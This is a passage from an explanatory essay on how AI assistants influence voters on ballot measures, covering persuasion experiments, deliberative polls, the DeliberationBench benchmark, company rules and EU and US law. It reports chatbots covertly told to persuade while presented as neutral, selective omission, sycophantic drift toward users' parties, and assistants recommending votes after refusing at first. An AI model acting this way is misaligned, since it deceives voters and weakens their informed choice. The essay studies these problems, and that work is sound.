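
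The trickery account, a version of which Noggle has defended, is the most useful for judging an assistant's answers. On this view, a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as believing something false, feeling an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or giving a consideration too much weight. The manipulator must also see it as a mistake, so a campaigner who sincerely passes on a false figure isn't manipulating anyone.

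By this standard, persuading people with accurate facts can look harmless, because facts are reasons that voters remain free to reject. One referee suggested that readers might find the results of Lin and colleagues mildly reassuring, given the poor quality of cable news and social media. Vargiu and Nai find it hopeful that people responded best to politeness and evidence.

But David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said in remarks carried by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The Question 4 experiment illustrates this. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the middle group to a "yes" or "no" chatbot, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy. Yet the two halves ended up 22.7 points apart. Random assignment makes it unlikely that they had different values to begin with, so most of the gap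 must have come from which arguments each half heard.

No answer can include everything, so an assistant has to choose which facts to include. The choice becomes manipulative when the assistant leaves out a fact because it would weaken the case for one side, yet presents the answer as a fair summary. For example, it would be manipulative to deliberately leave the likely loss of income tax out of a summary of Proposition 40, but not out of a speech the user had requested for the "yes" side. A fair summary should include the facts an informed opponent would most want the voter to know. Deliberative polls are meant to test whether people who hear both sides change their minds for better reasons.

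A chatbot given the same instructions for both sides can still choose its points unevenly, and a developer who checks only the instructions would miss this. In the covert experiment, the chatbot often argued for basic income without mentioning any drawbacks, but when it argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first.

The order of arguments is harder to judge, because one side has to come first. Putting "yes" first is not manipulative in itself, but always putting the favoured side last to give it the final word would be. A developer could randomise the order, which would even out any advantage across voters but not for a voter who reads only one answer. It also helps not to write the second argument as a rebuttal of the first, unless the first side gets a reply too.

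Loaded words can create an impression that the facts do not support. An opponent of inheritance tax might call it a "death tax", which suggests that everyone who dies pays it. Sometimes both terms are accurate but each favours a side, as with the two titles of California's Proposition 8. An assistant can then describe what would change in law and attribute the terms to the campaigns that use them. Repeating a user's loaded term without comment treats one side's description as neutral.

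An answer can appeal to emotion without manipulating the voter. Fear is reasonable if a measure would close the only hospital in a county, and an answer that hid the closure behind administrative language would leave the voter worse informed. Emotion becomes a problem when it replaces information. In the Canadian experiment, some chatbots had instructions to avoid facts, and one compared the Liberal leader Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters. The comparison gives no reason to think Carney would manage the economy well. On Question 4, a true story about a veteran who recovered from depression after taking psychedelics would be relevant, but a voter would also need to know how often people recover this way and how often they come to harm.

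This sort of appeal was also less effective. When chatbots argued without facts, the gap between the two sides fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. A rule that banned only emotional language would therefore miss most of what makes chatbots persuasive.

A hidden purpose can make an otherwise acceptable answer manipulative. Voters judge how much has been left out partly by who is speaking, so they read a campaign leaflet more warily than a library's summary. In the presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", although it had instructions to change their preference and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. They revealed this afterwards, as research ethics requires. A company that made the same false claim to its customers would be deceiving them even if every fact its AI gave was correct.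 A ban on mass campaign messaging might not cover this, because each voter would have started the conversation.

Disclosure removes the deception, but people can still be persuaded. Participants in the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than those who had chatted about autumn did, yet it still changed their views substantially. Awareness does seem to help somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. This gives anyone who wants to influence voters a motive to hide an assistant's bias. It also gives designers a practical test, which is that if an answer would lose much of its effect once the user learned why the assistant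 had worded it that way, the wording is probably manipulative.

The test does not cover slant that nobody intended. Grok's tendency to vote "no" on Swiss measures may have come from training unrelated to ballots. On Noggle's account, manipulation requires someone trying to lead the voter astray, and it is doubtful that a model can try in the relevant sense. But unintended slant still misleads the voter, so rules for assistants have to cover the content and balance of an answer as well as the intentions behind it. A company that learns of a slant and leaves it in place can no longer call it unintended.

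## Can deliberative polls show which changes of mind are sound?

Deliberative polls can't prove that a change of mind is sound, but they can help researchers notice when an assistant's influence on voters looks unusual. These polls record how a random sample of citizens change their views after studying both sides. Researchers need that comparison because the size of an assistant's influence doesn't show whether it treated voters well. In a 2026 experiment, conversations with six leading models moved average opinion in broadly the same directions as deliberation had, but did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

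### A weekend of deliberation before a real vote

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers interview a random sample of the public about a set of proposals, then send a briefing with the main arguments on each side to those who agree to take part. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend. They alternate between small groups, each with a trained moderator, and larger sessions in which they question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so participants can't choose to sit with others who share their views. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

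On 6 November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her governor-general with a president chosen by parliament. Two weeks earlier, 347 of the 1,220 people a polling firm had interviewed met in Canberra to deliberate. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, reports how the participants' views changed.

| Participants who... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
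| Approved of the proposal on the ballot | 57% | 73% |
| Preferred a president chosen by parliament | 21% | 64% |
| Preferred a directly elected president | 51.5% | 20.5% |
| Preferred to keep the monarchy | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| Knew that the prime minister could remove the president | 16% | 73% |
| Thought the flag would have to change | 59% | 8% |

About half the participants arrived wanting a directly elected president, which was not on the ballot. Many of them came to think that direct election would make the office political, and settled for the proposal they could vote on. But the country rejected the republic by 55% to 45%.

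Luskin and colleagues conclude that voters got the referendum "quite wrong", and that the republic would have won if everyone had learned and thought as much as the participants. They have some good evidence for this. The participants who knew most at the end had moved furthest towards "yes". Participants also don't seem to have simply gone along with their groups, since fewer than half of the groups moved further towards the side they had started on. The campaign probably doesn't explain the shift either. Among people who were interviewed but stayed at home, 51% had approved of the proposal, which then lost, so opinion outside the hall was probably drifting towards "no".

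But nearly all the changes in belief favoured the "yes" side, and not all of them corrected mistakes. The belief about the flag was an error that anyone could check. The share who expected more clashes between the president and the prime minister also fell, from 44% to 23%, but this was a prediction, and informed people could differ on it. Participants may have changed their minds because the evidence was good or because the "yes" side had better speakers. The weekend provides valuable evidence of what people conclude after a lot of study, but it doesn't show which of these reasons explains the change.

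### A page written by citizens

A deliberative poll informs only the people who attend. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state tried in 2010 and made permanent in 2011, lets other voters read what a small group has learned. A panel of 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spends four or five days on one measure, questioning independent experts and campaigners from both sides. It then writes a page for the official voter guide with its key findings and the best arguments for and against. In 2010, at least 14 panellists had to consider a finding both accurate and relevant for it to qualify.

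One of the first panels studied Measure 73, an initiative to lengthen minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. The panel opposed it by 21 to 3, according to *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017). In their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, Gastil and Knobloch tested how the citizens' page in the voter guide affected voters. Shortly before the election, they randomly assigned people who had not yet read the guide to see nothing, a letter introducing the guide, the official summary and cost estimate, or the citizens' page. In the first three groups, about two-thirds of those with a voting intention planned to vote "yes", compared with 40% of those who read the citizens' page.

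Most of the movement came from people who had been undecided in August. After reading the citizens' page, 78% of them opposed the measure, compared with 47% in the other groups. The measure still passed with 57%, partly because most voters never read the page.

The page also made people less ready to decide. Only 45% of its readers were willing to say "yes" or "no", compared with 56% of people who had seen nothing or only the letter, and 74% of those who had read the official summary. Readers of the official summary were also the most likely to say they had enough information, although their voting intentions matched those of people who had read nothing. This is a problem for anyone who judges an assistant by whether its users feel well informed, because a short, tidy answer may satisfy voters by raising no difficulties.

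It is less clear whether readers turned against Measure 73 because they knew more. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports that the page affected voters' knowledge as well as their intentions. But Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five states and found that only the Measure 73 page did not make voters' beliefs more accurate. That page also provides the clearest evidence that a citizens' page can change votes.

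Experiments covering all 13 panels found that reading a citizens' page improved voters' knowledge of the measures. The experiments involved 10,872 voters and 82 true-or-false claims. People who had not seen a citizens' page got 44% of the answers right, and reading one raised this by about 10 percentage points. On the measures where Gastil and colleagues could compare the two sources directly, readers of the citizens' page scored 50% and readers of the official guide 44%. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, which suggests that people were not just accepting the facts that suited their party. The researchers tested people soon after they had read the page, though, so the gains may not last. BallotBot's advantage over the official guide had disappeared a week later.

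Gastil argues that in a society where people hold different values, nobody has the standing to decide which votes are better, so he doesn't claim that the page produces better votes. But researchers can check whether voters' factual beliefs become more accurate and whether their choices fit their own values.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used deliberative polls to test AI models. They had 4,088 people discuss with a chatbot 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They argue that if a chatbot changes people's opinions much as deliberation does, that is some reason to think its influence is legitimate. People can accept this standard without first agreeing on which way opinion ought to move.

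Twenty-nine of the proposals concern taxes, benefits, energy and elections, and the rest concern how chatbots should behave. Some resemble real ballot measures, such as an annual wealth tax on the richest taxpayers and ranked-choice voting in state elections.

Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), had a conversation, and rated them again. The six models, all released in 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4. Their only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, whereas chatbots in most persuasion experiments are told to change people's minds. A prewritten opening message, which participants could edit, asked the model to be a discussion partner. A quarter of participants were a control group and talked about travel instead. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes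 on average.

About 44% of those who discussed US policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points in one direction or the other. Some of that movement is noise, because people often give slightly different ratings when asked the same question twice.

Hewitt and colleagues then calculated the average shift on each proposal and compared it with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in deliberation also tended to gain support in the conversations. For the US policy proposals, a link this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real connection. The chatbot proposals showed a similar link. The control group showed none, which suggests that the discussion itself moved people. However, this group was only a third as large, so a weak link would have been harder to detect.

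In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Overall disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, fell by 0.13 on the US policy questions in the polls. It rose by 0.11 in the conversations, but this rise was not clearly larger than the control group's.

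Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since it would leave the two parties as far apart as before. The format could also explain it. Participants in a deliberative poll spend days with people from the other party and hear questions they would never have thought to ask, while a chatbot user spends ten minutes alone and chooses the questions. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, because well-informed people can still disagree when their values differ. The result does show that a conversation with a chatbot is not a small-scale version of deliberation.

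The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference disappeared after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences. If the models do influence people alike, switching assistants gives voters little protection. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable but rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, so users' ratings of a chatbot may be a poor guide to how it influences them.

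### What matching averages can and cannot show

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on how large the numbers are or whether one set is always higher than the other. In this invented example, each number is the average change in support for a proposal.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
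| Second | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Third | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Both chatbots' shifts have a correlation of 1 with the poll's. Chatbot A moved people in the same directions as deliberation, but half as far. Chatbot B did the same but also added half a point of support to every proposal, so it made the first proposal more popular when deliberation had made it less popular. An equal push towards "no" on every proposal would also leave the correlation unchanged. Since two of the models in Barmettler's Swiss study voted "no" on nearly everything, a test for ballot measures should also report the average difference between the chatbot's shifts and the poll's, which here is 0 for Chatbot A and +0.5 for Chatbot B.

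Averages also don't show how each person's view changed. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each moves up by two points, they end at 4, 7 and 10, and the average rises from 5 to 7. If they instead end at 8, 6 and 7, the average is again 7, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure this kind of reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of participant pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped places. In the first case above, all three pairs keep their order, which gives +1. In the second, one pair keeps its order and two swap, which gives −1/3. In two online deliberative polls with nearly 8,000 participants from 32 countries, they found more reshuffling among people who deliberated than among people who only answered the surveys. The same calculation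 for chatbot conversations would show whether those conversations make people reconsider their positions or just push everyone the same way.

Even if every individual's change of mind matched, we would not know the reasons for it. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, acknowledge in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether users end up with true beliefs and whether models represent different views fairly.

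A positive correlation could also reflect a slant that chatbots and deliberative polls share. Experts help prepare the briefings, and models learn from text that includes much expert opinion. If both gave too little weight to some objection, they could shift opinion in the same direction, and the benchmark would count that agreement in the chatbot's favor.

The result also applies less directly to ballot measures than the wording of the proposals suggests. Most of the proposals are single sentences about what the country should do, like the Smartvote questions in Barmettler's study, whereas a ballot measure has details and costs. The 29 US policy proposals amount to fewer than 29 independent tests, since three of them concern ranked-choice voting for different offices.

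For these reasons, the benchmark is better at flagging possible bias than at ruling it out. If a model shifted opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation on many proposals, that pattern would need an explanation. But a model that passed could still be slanted on a particular measure.

### Objections to the standard

The briefing materials and the choice of experts can steer a deliberative poll's result. Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process is free of bias. Luskin and colleagues answered a similar objection to the Australian poll by pointing to eight deliberative polls on electricity in Texas, which had different participants, experts and briefings but produced very similar results. This is some evidence that chance differences between events have little effect, but weaker evidence against a slant that all the organisers share. Electricity supply may also be less divisive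 than the monarchy, the subject of the Australian poll.

Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark depends on a continual supply of new polls, which would require funding.

A chatbot might also inform people better than a deliberative poll does. If it supplied an important fact that the briefing had missed, its users could rightly move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, and the chatbot would score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues reply that researchers should investigate each large difference and worry most about those that benefit the company behind the model. That is sensible, but it requires people to judge the arguments, which the benchmark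 was partly meant to avoid.

The benchmark would lose its value if companies trained their models to match it. A model trained to reproduce the Australian result, for example, could learn to use whatever arguments led users to favour a republic. It would score perfectly, but its behaviour would be close to manipulation. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that the benchmark is not a training target and that a correlation of 1 is not the goal. They regard a correlation of zero or below as the warning sign. But the 65 proposals are public, so companies could train on them, and an outside tester would need new ones.

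Trying to shift voters in a particular direction would be contentious even if the assistant used only honest arguments. If a third of Australian voters had consulted an assistant that moved them by 16 points, as the weekend in Canberra moved its participants, the national "yes" vote would have risen from 45% to just over 50%. By Luskin and colleagues' reasoning, that result would have been better informed. A monarchist could fairly object that no company should have been trying to bring it about. An assistant can aim to present both sides well and leave researchers to check afterwards which way its users moved.

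### What could stand in for a poll

Few pending measures will have their own deliberative poll. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that these events demand a lot of time from participants. There is also little time to hold them, since California's 2026 measures received their proposition numbers only four months before the vote.

An older poll on a similar proposal is the easiest substitute. The wealth tax in the 2019 poll somewhat resembles California's Proposition 40, but participants considered a one-sentence proposal for a national, annual tax, while Proposition 40 was a one-time state tax with its own spending rules. Their change of mind is therefore weak evidence of how Californians would respond to the text of Proposition 40.

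A citizens' page is closer to the measure, because the panel studies the same text that voters will see. Oregon law still provides for one, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Memo on Rescheduling a Qualified State Ballot Measure* (2026). Where a page exists, a developer could check whether an assistant's explanation includes the panel's key findings and both sets of arguments. The assistant could also tell voters about the page, which Gastil's *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (2014) recommends as a better shortcut than party endorsements. If the assistant reports the panel's vote, it should add that this was the opinion of about two dozen people.

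Software may eventually make deliberation cheaper. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) investigates whether online discussions with an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of meeting in person. If they can, organisers might be able to hold a deliberative poll on a major measure after it qualifies for the ballot and before the vote.

For most measures, a small experiment is more realistic than a deliberative poll. Researchers could randomly assign some voters to discuss the measure with an assistant and others to spend the same time on a briefing approved by both campaigns. Before and after, everyone would answer factual questions and say how they intended to vote. If the assistant's users learned as much as the others but moved much further towards one side, researchers would have good reason to read the conversations. The experiment would miss what people learn from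 talking to one another, and a campaign might refuse to approve any briefing that hurt its case. If so, researchers could instead use the arguments each side had published in the official guide.

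## What do AI companies' own rules and the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that call for balanced answers on politics but barely mention ballot measures. Google, Meta and xAI have published much less. The main EU and US rules on AI and elections are aimed at systems that someone builds or pays for, so they mostly don't cover an ordinary answer to a voter's question.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

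The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its section "Seek the truth together" forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Steering includes hiding relevant facts, "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to discuss controversial topics. As written, the rule covers an accurate answer that leaves out one side's best facts.

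On contested questions, the model should make the best case for each position and give each one space in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule works for a question such as whether vaccines are safe, but it is hard to apply to a ballot measure. If polls showed 70% of voters in favour, "level of acceptance" could mean giving the "no" side less than a third of the answer. Australia's official referendum guide allows each side the same number of words, regardless of the polls.

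One of the Spec's sample answers is about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, which is close to the question voters faced on California's Proposition 40. The approved answer gives each side a paragraph, but the first describes economic benefits the tax "can" achieve, while the second attributes several of the harms to opponents and describes the rest as things that "may" happen. The difference is small, but it could lead a reader to think the benefits are better established.

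A user can also ask for only one side of an argument. The Spec's examples include an argument for limiting a city's buildings to three storeys, which could well be the subject of a local measure. But the model must not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or group. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the approved answer instead offers general arguments and information about his interests. Tailoring added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the ban covers one of the less effective methods.

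No user or developer can override the ban on targeted persuasion. Objectivity is a default that outside developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch off. In one example, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action to users who may not know about the instruction. OpenAI adds that some forms of deliberate deception break its usage policies.

The rules for ChatGPT itself are stricter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Only an explicit request should change the default. The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT drifted slightly towards users' own parties when its memory was on. That looks like a failure by this standard, since nobody had asked for it.

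OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the months before the 2026 midterms. On 18 August it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The clarification matters for voters who have the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed. On 29 October, five days before the election, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version adds a principle on helping users understand and decide for themselves, according to a German news report, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

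In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The most basic commitments, including the one on ChatGPT's objectivity, did not change. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models complied with the Spec in 72 to 89% of test prompts.

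### OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning

The clearest mention of ballot measures in these company rules concerns campaigners. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October) prohibits using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use them for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI also does not accept political advertising.

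A single voter who asks ChatGPT for the case for "yes" is presumably within the rules, since the Spec allows persuasive speeches for a general audience. But OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so a volunteer who wants 50 letters to neighbours can't tell whether that is too many. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), the tech policy analyst Tim Bernard compares the companies' published plans as of June. He notes that OpenAI's formal usage policy is stricter than its election page and bans "any use" for political campaigning.

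### Anthropic's constitution and system prompt

Anthropic sets out its principles in Claude's constitution, a public document it published in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with opposing politics. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also warns against false balance, so where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even when one side won't like it.

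Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026) summarizes the principle as treating different viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". This suits a ballot measure better than OpenAI's proportional rule, because the assistant explains the less popular side as fully as the more popular one.

Anthropic trains Claude on these values and repeats them in the system prompt for its own app. In the version it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic told the model to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, and to end with opposing views or disputed facts. Under that instruction, a user who asked for a speech for a "yes" vote would also get some objections. Companies that build their own products on Claude write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the same treatment.

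Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate and misleading information about voting, but it counts creating campaign content among legitimate requests. Its election page concentrates on dishonesty, whereas OpenAI restricts mass campaigning even when it is honest. A campaign that openly ran an accurate, one-sided chatbot for thousands of voters would break OpenAI's rule but might comply with Anthropic's. The Massachusetts experiment suggests that a ban on deception alone would still allow a good deal of influence.

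### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's default search still left out AI-written answers about elections when Bernard tried it in June 2026, but Google's Gemini chatbot and the search engine's AI Mode did answer. Google's election statement does not discuss political bias.

Meta's statement on the 2026 elections covers advertising, AI-generated images and influence campaigns, but not safeguards for its assistant, Meta AI. The company prohibits people from using its Llama models to create or promote disinformation. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI, and cites a San Francisco Standard report that the company's AI readily endorses candidates.

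The companies also disagree on whether refusing to answer is neutral. In the Spec, OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a divisive topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Bernard doubts that refusals are a sign of political bias. OpenAI's argument could apply literally to ballot measures, because a "no" usually keeps the status quo and voters who learn nothing may be more likely to vote "no", though the evidence for that is mixed. But a refusal that sends voters to the official guide may do less harm than a poor answer.

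### What the data partnerships cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects election information from state and local officials. ChatGPT uses its data on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other voting requirements. The Associated Press supplies vote counts only after the polls close. When users ask Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or "ballot information", it shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service.

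Democracy Works (2026) also lists "ballot information" in its data, which covers elections in every jurisdiction with more than 5,000 people. It doesn't specify whether this includes the text of measures or only that they are on the ballot. Unless it includes the text, an assistant has to rely on its training and web search to explain a measure. Before the midterms, Anthropic checked how often Claude searched the web for election questions. The topics Anthropic names are candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races.

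The companies have arranged official data for the questions with the most clear-cut answers. Their published principles do not specify which document an assistant should use for a measure's content, or whose cost forecast it should give. Balance between two sides also does not guarantee completeness, since Claude or ChatGPT could treat supporters and opponents of Proposition 40 equally well and still leave out the competing Propositions 41 and 42.

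### The EU AI Act's clause on referendums

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. An EU regulation on political advertising and a US order on federal purchases also relate to political influence or neutrality.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Start date | Does it reach an ordinary answer to a voter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: referendum clause | Mainly providers of systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
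| AI Act: manipulation ban | Anyone who offers or uses an AI system in the EU | 2 February 2025 | Only in extreme cases |
| AI Act: systemic risks | Developers of the most capable general models | 2 August 2025 | Indirectly |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | 10 October 2025 | Not unless it amounts to an advert |
| US order on neutrality | Federal agencies, and suppliers through contracts | 23 July 2025 | No, outside government use |

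The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for a campaign's logistics.

Whether a general assistant falls under this clause depends mostly on the word "intended". The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI and Anthropic present their assistants as general tools and promise not to steer voters, so an assistant that explains a measure is probably not high-risk. A company's promise of neutrality therefore helps to exempt it from the duties that would make it check for slant.

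However, the clause covers influence on how people vote and doesn't require that the system favour anyone. A chatbot that its makers advertise as help with a voting decision, as an AI voting advice application might be, is arguably meant to affect votes even if it is balanced. Only a court can settle the question, but the Act's preamble explains the clause as a protection against "undue external interference with the right to vote", which suggests that neutral help is not the target.

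A campaign that set up a general assistant to argue for "yes" would be an easier case. By changing the system's purpose, the campaign would take on a provider's duties. It would have to assess the risks, examine its data for bias, keep records, provide for human oversight and register the system with the EU.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this part of the list, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the clause will do little about unintended slant. For example, Grok's tendency to vote "no" on Swiss measures would not make Grok a system intended to influence referendums.

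### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act also prohibits some systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

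A company that secretly instructed its assistant to hide the facts against a measure could meet the first conditions, but the harm condition would be difficult to meet. The Act's preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular, and it is unclear whether a misinformed vote would count as harm. A voter might point to a higher tax bill, but would have to connect the bill to the assistant's answer, which the Swiss marriage-penalty case suggests would be hard. An assistant that slanted an answer by accident would probably not be using a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

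Another part of the Act, more relevant to ordinary assistants, requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 includes large-scale harmful manipulation among these risks. The code could give a developer reason to test whether its model sways voters, but it sets no standard for explaining a ballot measure.

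### Political advertising and federal purchases

The EU's political advertising regulation covers messages from political actors and messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or legislation. Normally someone pays for the message or produces it in-house as part of a campaign. The publisher must label it as a political advert and disclose who paid and which vote it concerns. An unpaid answer to a voter's question doesn't fit the regulation's definition of a political advert, but a sponsored answer would, and so might answers from an assistant whose owner had instructed it to campaign.

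President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A supplier can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

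The order doesn't apply to the version of ChatGPT or Claude that a voter uses at home, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It may still affect those versions, because a company that sells one model to both government and the public has a reason to train it to satisfy its largest customers. That might not make answers on ballot measures more balanced. The order's only named example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a supplier worried about its contract might watch for slant in one direction more than the other.

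In the US, companies' promises may have more legal force over everyday answers than any of these rules, because federal consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. If a company advertised its assistant as neutral but secretly had it argue against a measure, regulators could treat the advertising as deceptive. They would find it much harder to pursue ordinary failures of balance, partly because OpenAI openly says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

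## Should an assistant tell a user how to vote?

An assistant should not pick a side for a user, but it can help the user work out which vote fits their own values. That help is fairly safe when the measure's text answers the question, but much less safe when the answer depends on a disputed forecast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules discourage their models from pushing opinions, yet in 2026 several assistants told users whom to vote for after they rephrased the question.

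### What assistants recommended in 2026

Nearly all the reported cases of assistants telling users how to vote concern candidates or parties. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

A New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how two voters got recommendations from AI assistants. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot, asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude declined to say. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked it to find respected progressive groups and suggest strategic options. She wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. In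 Georgia, ChatGPT at first resisted telling Chris Johnson which candidate was the most libertarian. When he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. Both voters had said what they wanted, so the assistants were mostly applying the voters' own criteria.

In May 2026 BBC Wales tested six chatbots before the election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Summer's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes how reporters posed as three fictional voters and asked whom to vote for. Some chatbots refused at first, but after follow-up questions all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. They mostly agreed about two of the voters but not about the third, Lauren, a single lorry driver who rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT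 suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, both left of centre, while Grok suggested the right-wing Reform UK. Lauren's details don't point to any one party, so the chatbots must have added their own assumptions.

Few reports describe an assistant recommending how to vote on a ballot measure. In one, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok the ballot question on California's Proposition 50, which proposed a new congressional map, and asked how to fill it in. Grok replied that it couldn't vote on the writer's behalf, then gave a recommendation based on "nonpartisan reforms, reducing gerrymandering overall". The writer's question had not mentioned those priorities. A voter who cared most about offsetting a new Texas map that could favour Republicans would have needed a recommendation based on different priorities.

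In Los Angeles, Georgia and Wales, assistants that first refused to give voting advice gave it when the user tried again. The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate outright, which suggests that a single plain question seldom produces a recommendation. If an assistant refuses at first but answers on the second attempt, only users who persist get advice, which does not seem to protect anyone.

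### Five possible policies

The table shows how an assistant might have answered "How should I vote on Proposition 7?" in 2008, when California voted on whether to require utilities to produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025.

| Policy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Refuse the topic | Declines and links to the official voter guide |
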